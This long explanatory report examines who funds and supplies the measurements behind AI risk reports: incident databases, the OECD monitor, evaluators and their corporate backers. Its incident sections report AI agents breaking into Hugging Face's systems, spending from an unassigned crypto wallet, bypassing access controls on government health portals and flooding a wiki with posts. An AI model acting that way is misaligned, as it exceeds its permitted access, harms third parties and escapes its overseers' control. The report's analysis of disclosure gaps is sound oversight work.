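# Who pays for the measurements behind AI risk reports, dashboards and forecasts

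## Primary measurements and the reports built on them

AI risk reports, dashboards and forecasts describe how capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become, what harm they cause now and what harm they might cause later. Some are long annual documents with hundreds of references. Others are web pages of charts that are updated as data comes in, or sets of probabilities for future events. Ministers, journalists, company boards and researchers rely on them because few people have time to read the underlying studies, and even fewer could test an AI model themselves.

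AI risk reports, dashboards and forecasts rely mostly on measurements made by other organisations. A report might combine a count of accidents from one organisation with a test score or an estimate of computing power from another. These figures may be poor if the original work is underfunded, and they may favour AI companies if those companies provide the money or access. Either problem could carry over into every report that reuses the figures.

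A *primary measurement* is a figure or record that someone produces directly by observing, testing, counting or asking people. An *aggregator* is a report, dashboard, index or forecast that combines other people's primary measurements. Most figures in AI risk reports come from incident records, outside evaluations of models, estimates of computing power and surveys of experts.

### The four kinds of measurement

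Incident records list events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Each list's keeper decides what qualifies. A prominent example is the AI Incident Database, an open repository started in 2020. Its human editors check each submission against a threshold of AI involvement, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly compendium of AI data from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Entries include deepfake impersonations and wrongful arrests after biased face recognition. A list's *coverage* is the share of real events it captures. Nobody knows the coverage of an AI incident list, because nobody has a complete list to compare it with.

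In a *third-party evaluation*, an organisation other than the developer tests an AI model or examines the company behind it. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit, gives AI systems software tasks and compares the results with the time human professionals need. The AI Security Institute, part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading systems before their public release. Developers also run tests and report them in a *system card*, a document on a model's tests and risks that they publish at release. Outside testers normally need the developer's agreement to test a model before launch, so a tester with enough money may still lack access.

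*Training compute* is the total number of calculations that go into training a model, usually estimated in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers could publish this figure, but for the most capable systems they increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts, as Stanford HAI notes, so outsiders have to estimate it from the remaining information. The research group Epoch AI makes such estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research for governments, includes a chart from Epoch AI in which the largest training runs pass 10²⁶ FLOP.

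Expert surveys record what people believe. Researchers ask AI specialists, or people with good forecasting records, when something will happen or how likely it is. One pilot study, which Bengio and colleagues cite, asked how likely it was that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer among AI forecasting experts was 20%. Superforecasters, who are generalists with strong track records, put it at 8%. The result of a survey therefore depends on whom researchers ask, much as an incident count depends on which news sources it uses.

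### Where the line is hard to draw

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software collects news stories in many languages and classifies the ones that describe AI incidents. Although journalists have already reported these events, the monitor is better treated as a primary measurement than as an aggregator, because the monthly count of incidents doesn't exist until the software sorts the stories. The software can also misclassify stories at that stage. If relying on published accounts disqualified the monitor, it would also disqualify the AI Incident Database, whose editors work from journalism and academic writing. The two methods produce very different counts. In its peak month, January 2026, the OECD monitor had 435 incidents, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

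Benchmark indexes are harder to classify. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a benchmark index combines scores from several benchmarks, often built by different teams. Running a model on the tasks and marking its answers is primary measurement, even if someone else wrote the tasks. Weighting and averaging the scores is aggregation. Copying a score from a system card is also aggregation, because the developer made the original measurement. A reader therefore needs to know who ran the test behind each score.

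A publication called an index can still be a primary measurement. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes the AA-Omniscience Index, which runs from −100 to 100 and weighs wrong answers against right ones across 6,000 questions. The company developed the benchmark and tested the models itself, so the index is a primary measurement. In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues chart progress on four well-known benchmarks in programming, mathematics and science, and they credit the chart to Epoch AI's benchmarking hub. A flaw in one of those benchmarks would pass through Epoch AI and the Safety Report to the ministers who read it. Bengio and colleagues warn of one such flaw, which is that many models may have trained on the test questions, inflating their scores.

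Some organisations both produce and reuse data, so the two labels fit pieces of work better than institutions. Stanford HAI mostly reuses data, but in 2024 and 2025 it and the consultancy McKinsey & Company surveyed business leaders and found that 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in each year. The AI Index is a producer of that figure.

### One figure, from the database to the chart

The AI Incident Database collects accounts of events written by journalists and researchers. Someone submits an account, and an editor decides whether AI played a large enough part in the event for it to be included. When Stanford HAI drew on the database for its 2026 report, the editors had recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024.

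Stanford HAI printed the AI Incident Database's count in its chapter on responsible AI, with a chart going back to 2012. The authors write that manual review gives better records but slows additions and tilts coverage towards English-language media and highly visible events. In a footnote they warn that the totals keep changing, including those for past years, so their chart may not match the live database. They also print the OECD's much larger count, but prefer the AI Incident Database for its reliability and "stable incident records", which is slightly at odds with their warning about revisions.

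Many readers of a report of nearly 400 pages will read only its list of top takeaways. In that list, Stanford HAI gives the same two numbers without naming the database or including any of the warnings. The only caution left is the word "documented", which is missing from the bold heading's phrase "incidents rising sharply".

Our World in Data, an online publisher of charts on global problems, retrieved the series a week after the Index came out. Its *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) credits "AI Incident Database via AI Index Report (2026)", naming both the producer and the intermediary. The publisher's own notes include several of Stanford HAI's caveats.

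| Caveat or context | Stanford HAI, chapter | Stanford HAI, top takeaways | Our World in Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the database | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reliance on public sources such as journalism | Yes | No | Yes |
| Likely gaps in some regions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Revision of past totals | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tilt towards English-language media | Yes | No | No |
| Slow pace of manual additions | Yes | No | No |
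| The larger OECD count | Yes | No | No |

Our World in Data is two steps removed from the database, yet it kept more of the caveats than Stanford HAI kept in its own summary. The difference seems to depend on how much room each writer had and how much each wanted a clean sentence. The most useful thing missing from the Our World in Data notes is probably the OECD comparison, which shows that a second method also finds a steep rise and that the level of the count depends heavily on the method.

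The description of the series has also changed. The notes to the previous edition of the chart, Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), described the database as tracking "ethical misuse of AI" and added that no agreed standard for "serious" incidents had emerged. The 2026 notes refer to cases where AI systems "caused or nearly caused harm" and omit the remark about standards. A self-driving car that nearly hits a cyclist fits the newer description much better than the older one, but the chart still shows the series as one continuous line.

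Stanford HAI and Our World in Data did not recount the incidents. Our World in Data describes its processing of the data as "minor". If the database's editors missed a class of events, it is missing from the Index and the chart too. That would be a *common-source error*, one that several aggregators share because they use the same primary measurement.

### Who backs the AI Index

In the introduction to the 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI says that organisations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the field's data, and it describes the Index as independent. Some of the Index's backers also have such a stake. For the edition covering 2023, Stanford HAI named five supporting partners: Google, OpenAI, the US National Science Foundation, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and the analytics company Quid. An unofficial wiki, *AI Index* (2026), lists the same five for the 2026 edition and adds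 Infosys, an IT services company. The wiki is weaker evidence than a Stanford page, but if it is right, two leading AI developers still support the report.

The amounts of most of these contributions are harder to find than the contributors' names. Open Philanthropy's grant page *Stanford University — AI Index* lists $78,000 in September 2021. Stanford HAI says on its *AI Index* website that it relies on philanthropic support, and it invites gifts there.

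People from companies also help run the project. Stanford HAI (2026) says a steering committee "leads" the annual report. Five of the 18 committee members for the 2026 edition have a company affiliation: Jack Clark (Anthropic), James Manyika (Google), Juan Carlos Niebles (Salesforce), Yoav Shoham (AI21 Labs) and Terah Lyons (JPMorgan Chase). All of these companies except JPMorgan Chase develop AI models. The membership has since changed, and Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index* lists Clark as emeritus, Manyika as a member, and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce Research, as co-chair and chair-elect.

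Companies also supply data. Stanford HAI thanks GitHub and LinkedIn, both Microsoft subsidiaries, along with McKinsey, Epoch AI, Quid and a few others for data. Quid is also a supporting partner.

The 2026 edition includes results that its corporate backers probably disliked, so their involvement doesn't mean that they write the conclusions. AI companies' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and a table of the responsible-AI benchmarks that developers report is mostly empty. Any influence the companies have is more likely to be on the choice of topics and data sources, which outsiders can't easily judge from a finished report.

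### Who backs the International AI Safety Report

The UK government commissioned the interim 2024 version of the Safety Report and picked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The 2026 edition is Crown property. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the report's advisory panel. The report's secretariat, which administers the work, has nine people from the UK AI Security Institute and five from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec with which Bengio is affiliated. In 2024 the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced that it provided the secretariat, a role it has had from the start.

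So a producer of evaluations helps to run a report that assesses evaluations. How much this matters depends on the secretariat's powers. Under the UK government's rules for the first edition, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the secretariat advises on who joins the writing group, collects the advisory panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow. The chair has the final say on scope, writers and wording. The rules also require the writers to acknowledge the limits of the evidence and to be open about contributors' interests. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team had full discretion over the content. On paper, then, the institute's role is administrative. Proposing writers and handling edits does give it some influence, but nothing in the public documents suggests that it has used this to favour its own results.

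The overlap with other producers is at least as close. The writing group includes Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Nestor Maslej is a core writer of the Safety Report and an affiliated researcher at the AI Index. This overlap helps because the person who made an estimate knows best where it is weak, but that person also has the least reason to dwell on the weakness in print. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers of the draft, and the writers incorporated reviewers' comments where they thought it appropriate.

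### A capability figure and its producer

Bengio and colleagues state in the Safety Report's opening list of key developments that AI agents can now "reliably complete" some coding jobs that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. (The report is from February 2026, and newer models have gone well past half an hour.) The statement has no reference there, but the chapters on capabilities cite *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a 2025 paper by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR.

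METR measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before an AI system's success rate falls below a set threshold. In the summary, "reliably" means an 80% success rate. The chapters give the corresponding task length as 30 minutes in one place and 25 in another. At a 50% success rate, it rises to just over two hours. The choice of threshold therefore changes the headline number about fivefold, but readers of the summary can't tell that anyone made a choice.

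As with the incident count, Bengio and colleagues explain the weaknesses in the chapter but leave them out of the summary. They point out that many professions would not accept an 80% success rate. The test tasks may also overstate progress, they write, because they leave out the messier features of real software work, such as incomplete information and coordination with others.

Aggregators can also introduce inconsistencies. The chapter on future capabilities gives two figures for how much training compute for the largest models will grow by 2030: 125-fold in the opening summary and, if the current trend continues, roughly 3,000-fold in the main text. The figures differ by a factor of 24, probably because they count from different starting dates. At the main text's rate of fivefold growth a year, compute grows 125-fold in three years and 3,125-fold in five.

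The Safety Report's one direct sign of dependence on AI companies is an asterisk in its reference list. It marks any work published by a for-profit AI company and any paper with a majority of authors from such companies, so system cards get one and METR's paper doesn't. The asterisk doesn't show who paid for a study or who let the authors use the model. A nonprofit's paper would be unmarked even if the developer had provided free credits for the tests and had the right to review the text.

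### The two arguments

*Underfunding* is a gap between a measurement's funds and the cost of meeting a stated standard of coverage, accuracy and timeliness. The argument from underfunding runs:

1. The measurements cost more than their producers receive.
2. The shortfall lowers the quality of the figures.
3. Aggregators do not correct for it.

If all three premises hold, judgments about AI risk that rely on aggregators are less accurate than they would be with enough funding for the primary measurements.

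The first premise means little without the stated standard, because any organisation could find a use for more money. A database that sets out to record prominent cases in English, and does so, is not underfunded by this definition, however many other cases it misses. The second premise can be false even if the first is true, because a producer that is short of money might publish fewer figures and keep each one sound, or find volunteers.

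The argument from dependence has the same shape:

1. Producers rely on AI companies.
2. That reliance changes what they find or publish.
3. Aggregators do not correct for it.

The argument that judgments about AI risk lean in the companies' favour has two premises. The first is that the people making the judgments rely on the companies, and the second is that this reliance affects what they find. Reliance can be *financial dependence*, which means taking money from a party with a stake in the result, or *access dependence*, which means needing a measured company's models, computing credits, data or permission to publish. Contracts and acknowledgements are enough to settle the first premise in most cases. The second is much harder to establish, because it requires a comparison with what the same people would have found if they had not depended on the company. AI evaluation offers few such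 comparisons, so it helps to look at auditing, credit rating and drug trials, where researchers have had decades to collect them. It is also not always clear which results suit a company. A developer may want a low score on a test of dangerous behaviour and a high score on a test of skill, and some tests partly measure both.

Both arguments share the third premise, and whether it is true depends on what counts as correcting a number. In the strict sense, an aggregator has to change the number or widen the range around it. Stanford HAI did neither with the 362 incidents, and would have had difficulty doing so without knowing the database's coverage. In a looser sense, adding a warning or a second source is enough. Stanford HAI meets that standard in its chapter but not in its takeaways, and the Safety Report's asterisks address company authorship but not funding or access.

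Underfunding and dependence on the measured companies are also connected. A producer that is short of money can often close the gap fastest by taking funds or free credits from the companies it measures, and one that refuses them has fewer resources for its measurements.

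## Incident records: what is counted and who pays

Other reports use 362 incidents from the AI Incident Database, whose editors decided case by case what counted as an incident. The OECD's monitor uses different definitions and a different method, which helps explain why its totals are much higher.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an *AI incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to one of those harms but hasn't.

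The AI Incident Database defines an incident more broadly, as any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, explains that editors count an event as a near harm, or *near miss*, if AI would have caused harm in slightly different circumstances. It gives the example of a group of Uber's self-driving cars that ran red lights. The database lists dangers that haven't yet produced any event separately, as "issues", which roughly match the OECD's hazards.

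In the database, a *report* is one article or document about an incident. The database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), so counting reports as incidents would overstate the number of incidents more than fourfold.

The difference between the definitions matters in ordinary cases. In December 2026, bank staff and police stopped an 81-year-old man in Taiwan from sending money to a scammer who had used AI-generated photos. He lost nothing, so the case is a hazard under the OECD's definition. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* still classifies it as an incident, on the grounds that AI had led to an "attempted harm". The AI Incident Database's rules would allow it to be listed as an incident.

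Incidents are harder to count when one campaign has many victims. Paeth and colleagues call an incident a *variant* if it shares its causes, type of harm and AI system with a known one. If a group used a single tool to make fake sexual images of a thousand people, the thousand cases would therefore fall under one entry. For disinformation campaigns, the editors give an episode its own entry if journalists have covered it in enough detail, as they did with a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. Otherwise the whole campaign gets one entry. The total therefore depends partly on how journalists cover a campaign.

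Counting every victim or image separately would create a different problem. After xAI updated its chatbot Grok in late December 2025, users produced 6,700 sexualised images of real people an hour, by one estimate reported in Time. One day at that rate would produce about 160,000 images, eight times the number of records in the OECD monitor's entire history. All other kinds of harm would become a small share of the total. But if the episode counts as one incident, it has the same weight as one man's romance scam. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists how to count such episodes among the field's unsettled questions.

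A failure that only a company's own staff have seen may meet all of these definitions and still be on neither list, because both lists depend on public accounts. It can appear only if the company discloses it or someone outside finds it.

### How the AI Incident Database makes a record

A record usually starts with a link to a news article, which anyone can submit. The database runs a leaderboard to encourage submissions. If the event qualifies, an editor decides whether the article describes a new incident or is another report on an existing one. A new incident gets a number, a title, a date and a list of the organisations involved. Researchers can then add labels for the type of harm or the technical cause, but they have never labelled the full list. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the database had more than 750 incidents, and 214 of them had labels from its main classification of harms.

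Editors also search for incidents themselves. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 109 entries added to the database between February and April 2026. Some were recent events, but much of the work went into older incidents the editors had missed, especially those reported in media outside the English-speaking world. A jump in entries from one region can therefore result from a few weeks of searching its media.

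The database is weakest on harms that nobody writes an article about. A chatbot with millions of users can give thousands of people the same wrong answer without producing a story about any of them. Harms to society are also difficult, because there may be no identifiable victim. The editors include some of these, such as a report that YouTube recommended election-fraud videos mostly to people who already doubted the result, but they find them the hardest to compare with other incidents. Even for well-covered events, the articles rarely explain what went wrong technically.

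### How the OECD monitor makes a record

The OECD's monitor takes in far more material, and people do much less of the work. Since November 2024 the process has had five steps:

1. Event Registry, a news intelligence platform, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". It passes on the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, removes events that look irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
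3. The models classify each article within an event, and the most common label wins. If two of an incident's three articles look like hazards, it becomes a hazard.
4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and labels, using three articles from highly ranked outlets.
5. The software finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

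The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles will probably appear as a separate event, so a scandal that returns to the news when a trial begins may count twice. Duplicates also occur within the four days. On 4 December 2026 the monitor had two records of the same fall in Bitcoin's price, which investors blamed on fears that AI would break its encryption.

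The more serious problem for anyone who quotes the total is that hazards can include events in which nothing has gone wrong. On 6 December 2026, the monitor showed eight records dated 5 December, and five were hazards. Three of those five were a speech about the risks of AI by the head of MI6, the UK's foreign intelligence service; a warning from the investor Jaan Tallinn; and a $10 million fund that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had launched to prepare for AI-driven code-breaking.

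Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) show in *Whose Risks Count?* how much cleaning the monitor's data needs. They screened its records for actual harm, merged the duplicates, and combined the result with two hand-curated lists, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. The hand-curated lists supplied 2,872 and the monitor added 6,129, more than twice as many. Three months later the monitor had about 19,660 records in total, so most of its records must be hazards, duplicates, or events that are also on the other lists. Automation seems worth having for coverage, as long as someone checks the output before counting it.

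### What the OECD's trend figures show

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) gives a monthly average of 92 media-reported incidents in 2022 and 324 in 2025, but incidents stayed roughly stable as a share of AI-related news.

The number of incidents equals the number of AI news events multiplied by the share of them that are incidents. If that share hardly changed while incidents rose from 92 to 324, AI news events must also have grown about three and a half times, and that growth accounts for nearly all of the rise. The figures therefore don't support the idea that harm makes up a larger share of AI news than before. They are also a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who presents the rise as a measure of how much more dangerous AI has become.

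A stable share also doesn't show that AI is no more dangerous than before, because a rate of harm has to be measured against how much people use AI, and the share is measured against the amount of AI news. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 AI news events describe harm in one month, and 30 out of 3,000 do so in a later month. The share is 1% both times. If AI use grew tenfold in between, harm per use fell by 70%, but if use grew by half, harm per use doubled. The share could also stay stable because newsrooms give a steady portion of their AI coverage to harm, regardless of how much harm occurs.

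*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) makes the same point about the monitor's rising counts, which mix media attention, wider deployment and harm per use. The usual remedy is to divide the counts by a better measure of exposure. For self-driving cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses miles driven in California, which is a fairly direct measure. For deepfakes, it had to estimate use from the popularity of open-source tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is much less direct.

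The OECD also changed its method between 2022 and 2025, the two years it compares, replacing the older machine-learning techniques the monitor used before November 2024. It has been relabelling the earlier records with the new models, but until it finishes, some of the difference between the two years may come from the switch. The share may not have stayed stable either. In December 2026, the OECD wrote on the monitor's home page that incidents had "gone down as a share of all AI news".

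The OECD paper also sorts incidents into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and describes which are rising or falling, again as shares of the total. A theme whose share halved between 2022 and 2025 would still have grown by about three-quarters in absolute terms.

### Who pays for the AI Incident Database

In 2018, Sean McGregor began the work that became the database, with help from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition. He later co-founded the Responsible AI Collaborative to run it. Open Philanthropy gave the Collaborative $100,000 in 2023 to maintain the database. The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the US nonprofit UL Research Institutes, has supported the database with labour by taking over development of its code, according to the institute's *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents*. Three of the five people who wrote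 the editors' paper, including McGregor, listed UL Research Institutes as their affiliation.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote in its *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"* that the incident databases of the time depended on reports from the public, volunteers who entered data, and "inconsistent funding from donations".

In January 2026, the database appealed for money. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) wrote that hosting costs had spiked in December, when traffic outgrew what the servers could handle for free. The database had more than 400,000 active users in 2025, and in November alone it sent out enough data for nearly 80,000 downloads of the whole collection. The appeal includes no budget, target or standard that the database can't afford to meet, so it doesn't establish underfunding in the strict sense. It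 does establish that costs rose with popularity while income didn't, because the people who download the data pay nothing.

McGregor wants the money to come mainly from the governance, risk and compliance industry, which sells companies help with rules and risks. He wrote that philanthropic funds are not "well-suited to project maintenance", and invited readers to correct him. Open Philanthropy's grant was for maintenance, so philanthropy can pay for it. McGregor may mean that it rarely keeps paying, since foundations tend to prefer new projects and a database needs money every year. Compliance firms have a lasting commercial reason to want the data. McGregor notes that companies already buy advertisements on Google searches for the database's address.

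The Collaborative therefore planned a one-year trial with a limited number of "independent AI safety and compliance organizations", led by the firm Trustible. Sponsors would get early and guaranteed access to the data, joint branding opportunities, and "direct input into the development of the database".

McGregor doesn't explain what direct input means. It could be as harmless as asking for a better search tool, or it could affect where editors search, which labels they add first, or how much AI involvement an event needs to qualify. Any of these last three would change the counts. Compliance firms sell protection against AI failures, so they benefit from a long, up-to-date list, while an AI developer would usually prefer a short one.

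If sponsorship biases the database, it will probably do so through the choice of topics. A compliance firm's customers worry about chatbot errors and voice-clone fraud. They have less reason to worry about a police officer using a licence-plate reader to track a woman, an incident also in the database. If editors spent more of their time on the incidents that worry these customers, the database would over-represent harms to businesses, even if nobody removed an entry. A company named in an incident might also be a sponsor's client and want gentler wording. The trial was only starting when McGregor wrote, so there is no evidence yet either way. The database publishes its editors' guide and full downloadable copies of its data, so an outsider could compare entries from before and after sponsorship.

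### Who pays for the OECD monitor

The OECD develops the monitor with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a US charity, but doesn't publish the amount. Neither the foundation nor the OECD sells AI models, so the monitor has little *financial dependence* on the companies in its records.

The OECD's monitor depends on suppliers. Event Registry decides which outlets to follow and which events get an AI tag, and the monitor can't record anything that Event Registry leaves out. OpenAI's models classify the stories, and Microsoft's cloud service processes the data. OpenAI's models therefore help determine whether a story about OpenAI counts as an incident. That looks bad, though the models are commercial products and OpenAI doesn't need to know how customers use them. The OECD could test for favouritism fairly cheaply by running a few thousand stories through another developer's model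 and comparing the labels.

### Why companies and governments supply few records

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would share their own incident data. Eight years later, they mostly haven't, and in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames liability law. People who sue over a faulty product have to show that it harmed them. An incident record is a written account of harm, often with an explanation of its cause, and a court can order a company to hand it over. The companies that understand a failure best therefore have the strongest reason not to write it down. The legal risk is growing. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits waiting on the result.

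Companies do keep substitutes for incident records, such as bug reports and user complaints, which avoid the words "harm" and "incident". McGregor advises them to have in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This might well make products safer, but it wouldn't add to the public record. The same goes for confidential sharing. MITRE, a US nonprofit, runs a site where companies can privately report attacks on their AI systems, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*.

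US securities law is a partial exception, because listed companies must publicly disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. To test how much this reveals, Allmendinger and colleagues took 1,901 incidents for which the company involved had made filings both before and after, and checked whether the filings mentioned that type of risk. For half of the incidents, the filings never mentioned it. Companies had disclosed the type of risk behind 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable information. For example, when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, Google's parent company mentioned no matching risk in its filings before or after. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

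Governments are used to collecting data on software security flaws, which most companies accept as useful. Collecting data on harm means a political fight, because that data could cost powerful companies money in court. McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents and broaden the collection later.

### What the law requires

Sidhu and colleagues compare the main legal duties, and the table adds two bills before the US Congress.

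| Rule | Events covered | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Market surveillance authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury after theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights, or after loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in urgent cases |
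| H.R. 9333 (proposed) | Vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws | None, as reporting is voluntary | National Institute of Standards and Technology |
| H.R. 9477 (proposed) | Dangerous incidents, including attempts to evade human oversight | 7 days from discovery | Department of Commerce |

New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition. Both laws apply only to developers of the most advanced models, and Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies only to providers of systems that the EU Act classes as high-risk. Most events in the AI Incident Database would not have to be reported under any of these laws. EU reports also add little to public counts, because they go to the authorities and not to the public.

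A case from July 2026 showed how narrow the reporting duties are. During a security test with inadequate safeguards, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. GovAI recommends that the rules cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and a company's internal use.

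The summary in the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary reporting programme with common definitions and a national database. McGregor welcomed the bill in June 2026, and shared definitions would make the counts easier to compare. But if he is right that fear of lawsuits keeps companies from reporting, a voluntary programme won't change much unless it comes with legal protection. H.R. 9477, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would make reporting compulsory, and PYMNTS reports that the Commerce Department would have to pass the most serious cases to Congress within 48 hours.

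### Failures that only the developer could see

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set up a web page for incidents in which its models had misbehaved. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company added six cases in September 2026 and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems. By mid-October the page had 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) found that most of them dated from May or June, but that OpenAI hadn't discovered or disclosed them until months later.

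The last four cases on the page happened in June, and OpenAI didn't know about three of them until August or September. In one, a model trying to complete a test found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and made a payment from it. In another, which OpenAI rated critical, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these embarrassing cases with details that no journalist could have obtained. But it chose which cases to include and how to rate their severity, so the count of 19 doesn't measure how often its models misbehave. Comparing companies on such counts would be even more misleading, because a developer that looks hard and publishes what it finds will seem more dangerous than one that does neither. Matias and Zhang write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*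 (2026) that after the Hugging Face case, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that had gone undiscovered or undisclosed.

AI incidents can take months to be disclosed, as the breach of an Australian government website shows. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the responsible agency 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*. The model had reached public and non-public files, though OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*. The public heard about the breach only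 around 24 September, and the government caused some of that further delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites emails and texts that show hold-ups in Canberra.

Neither the AI Incident Database nor the OECD monitor could have recorded the breach in June, because there was no public account of it. This problem, *access dependence*, affects even incident lists that take no money from AI companies. More funding would help them find events that journalists have covered, including in languages the editors don't often search, but it would help much less with events inside a developer's own systems.

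Outsiders can sometimes find these events without the company's help. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws wouldn't cover such events. The EU's rules for the most capable models wouldn't cover this one either, because the posts caused no security breach or measurable harm. The researchers could reconstruct what had happened only because the wiki had kept its edit history, including deleted pages.

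## Independent evaluations: who pays the evaluators

Incident lists miss failures that only a developer's own staff can see. Outside evaluators can sometimes find these failures before they harm anyone, but this requires the developer's permission to examine its systems, as well as money for staff and computing. Evaluators who describe themselves as independent get that money from foundations, governments and, in some cases, the developers they test.

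### Evaluations, audits and red-teaming

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an *evaluation* as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses an AI system or the organisation that operates it. METR's measurements of the length of tasks that a model can complete are one example. *Verification* is the narrower task of confirming whether a specific claim, such as a company's figure for training compute, is true. In an *audit*, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims, so that other people can trust that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

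Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. At the first level, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

*Red-teaming* is a kind of evaluation in which testers attack a model, for example by trying to get around its safeguards as a criminal might. It can show that a model has a weakness, but failing to find one is poor evidence that none exists, because the testers may not have tried hard enough.

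A developer can test its own model or hire an outside organisation to do so. An outside organisation can also test the model with money from a foundation or a government. Any test by an outside organisation counts as a third-party evaluation, whoever pays for it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluations typically happen when a company opts in or when it commissions and pays for them. They argue that the company controls the terms in both cases.

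Outside testers also do different jobs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, lists three: checking the developer's own tests, for instance by rerunning them; testing the model with methods the assessors choose; and supplying expertise or staff the developer is short of, which is closer to outsourcing. So readers can't assume that an outside organisation named in a system card was there to challenge the developer.

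Lama Ahmad of OpenAI described three ways the company uses or supports outside evaluation, at an event summarised on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. OpenAI recruits outside red-teamers through its own network, works with specialist assessors such as government AI safety institutes, and funds independent research on evaluation methods. The work with government institutes is the clearest case of testing that someone other than OpenAI pays for.

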